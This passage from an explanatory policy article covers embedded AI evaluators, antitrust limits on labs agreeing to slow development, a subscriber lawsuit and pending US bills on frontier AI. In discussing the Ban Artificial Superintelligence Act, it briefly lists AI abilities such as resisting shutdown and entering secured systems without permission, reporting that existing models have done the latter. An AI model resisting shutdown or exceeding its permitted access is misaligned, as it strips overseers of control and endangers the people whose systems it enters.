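Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors are usually government officials who can order a bank to change its practices. METR is a private organisation and needs the lab's permission to work there. If a lab can remove evaluators after a critical report, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. A law could solve this by guaranteeing their access and specifying whom they should inform.

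Since the September essay, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that the White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. That overstates the similarity, since the accord's outside auditor checks whether controls work but is not promised employee-like access.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Each lab can lawfully decide on its own to spend longer on safety, but if the labs agree to do so, a court could treat their agreement like one among carmakers to delay better engines.

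On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in federal court in California and asked to represent other subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination happened mostly on 12 September but began to take shape with the July letter, whose signatories had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

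The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This makes their case harder to win, because many of the executives' public statements were requests for rules. The plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies agreed on something among themselves. Four days after the plaintiffs filed the lawsuit, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day, which seems inconsistent with a joint slowdown.

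Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because companies that lose a private antitrust case pay three times the damage. If a court found that 20 million subscribers had each lost $10, the companies would owe $600 million.

In 1978 the Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The case concerned an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. AI labs could defend a pact to slow down by arguing that it protects the public, but they would face much the same objection.

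Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Both can be right, since labs can share warnings about attacks or accept evaluators without taking the riskier step of agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

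The government could help in at least three ways:

- The Justice Department could state that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. Labs would then have less to fear from federal lawyers, but customers and states could still sue.
- Labs could set up a joint project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standards work against the harm to competition. But the act exists to encourage joint research, and an agreement to do less research fits that purpose badly.
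- Congress could exempt an agreement from antitrust law or set the limit itself. If Congress set the limit, labs would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement at all. It would also bind companies that refused to join.

The accord carries a smaller legal risk. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. These meetings are much easier to defend if they cover how to audit a model rather than when to release it.

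### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced or announced several bills that would bind every large lab. The bills differ in what would bring a model under the law, who would judge it and what the public would learn.

| Bill | What triggers it | Who decides | What labs would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for larger companies | Licensed private verifiers assess the largest labs; the Commerce Secretary can stop work in an emergency | Model cards and safety frameworks |
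| Josh Gottheimer's bill, introduced in November | Developing one of the most advanced models | The NSA gets access before release | Unknown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September | Abilities such as speeding up AI research or resisting shutdown | Congress imposes a pause until a new federal agency exists | Unknown |
| AI Kill Switch Act, planned | A catastrophic incident of certain kinds | The Homeland Security Secretary can order a shutdown | Unknown |
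| Human Control Over AI Act, planned | A model's ability to improve itself | Congress imposes a ban until safeguards are in place | Unknown |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. Its verifiers would judge whether a lab's published framework, if followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when the lab uses its models internally. This goes beyond the annual audit in Illinois, which does not judge the framework itself. According to Amuse on X, the Commerce Department would license the verifiers through a new Under Secretary for AI Security.

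The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would go further than the current federal review, which doesn't cover development or internal use. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps before a risk becomes imminent.

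OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside audits, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gottheimer thinks private audits are not enough. His approach would give the public less reason to worry that labs might choose lenient auditors, but it would rely on federal testers who are short of money.

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties do not limit how fast a lab may improve its models. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, is preparing a version that would add disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Officials would then know more about the process that most worries Amodei, but they would still need another rule to slow it. Trahan's version would also leave stricter state laws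 in place, whereas the original would have overridden many of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would slow the race by pausing advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence may be broader than the name suggests. Its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, and existing models have done both. How broad the definition is would depend on how many of the criteria a model had to meet.

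Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards. This could make staff more willing to refuse a reckless order, but less willing to report their own mistakes unless the bill protected those who did.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump, who has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, could veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not yet agreed to her changes.
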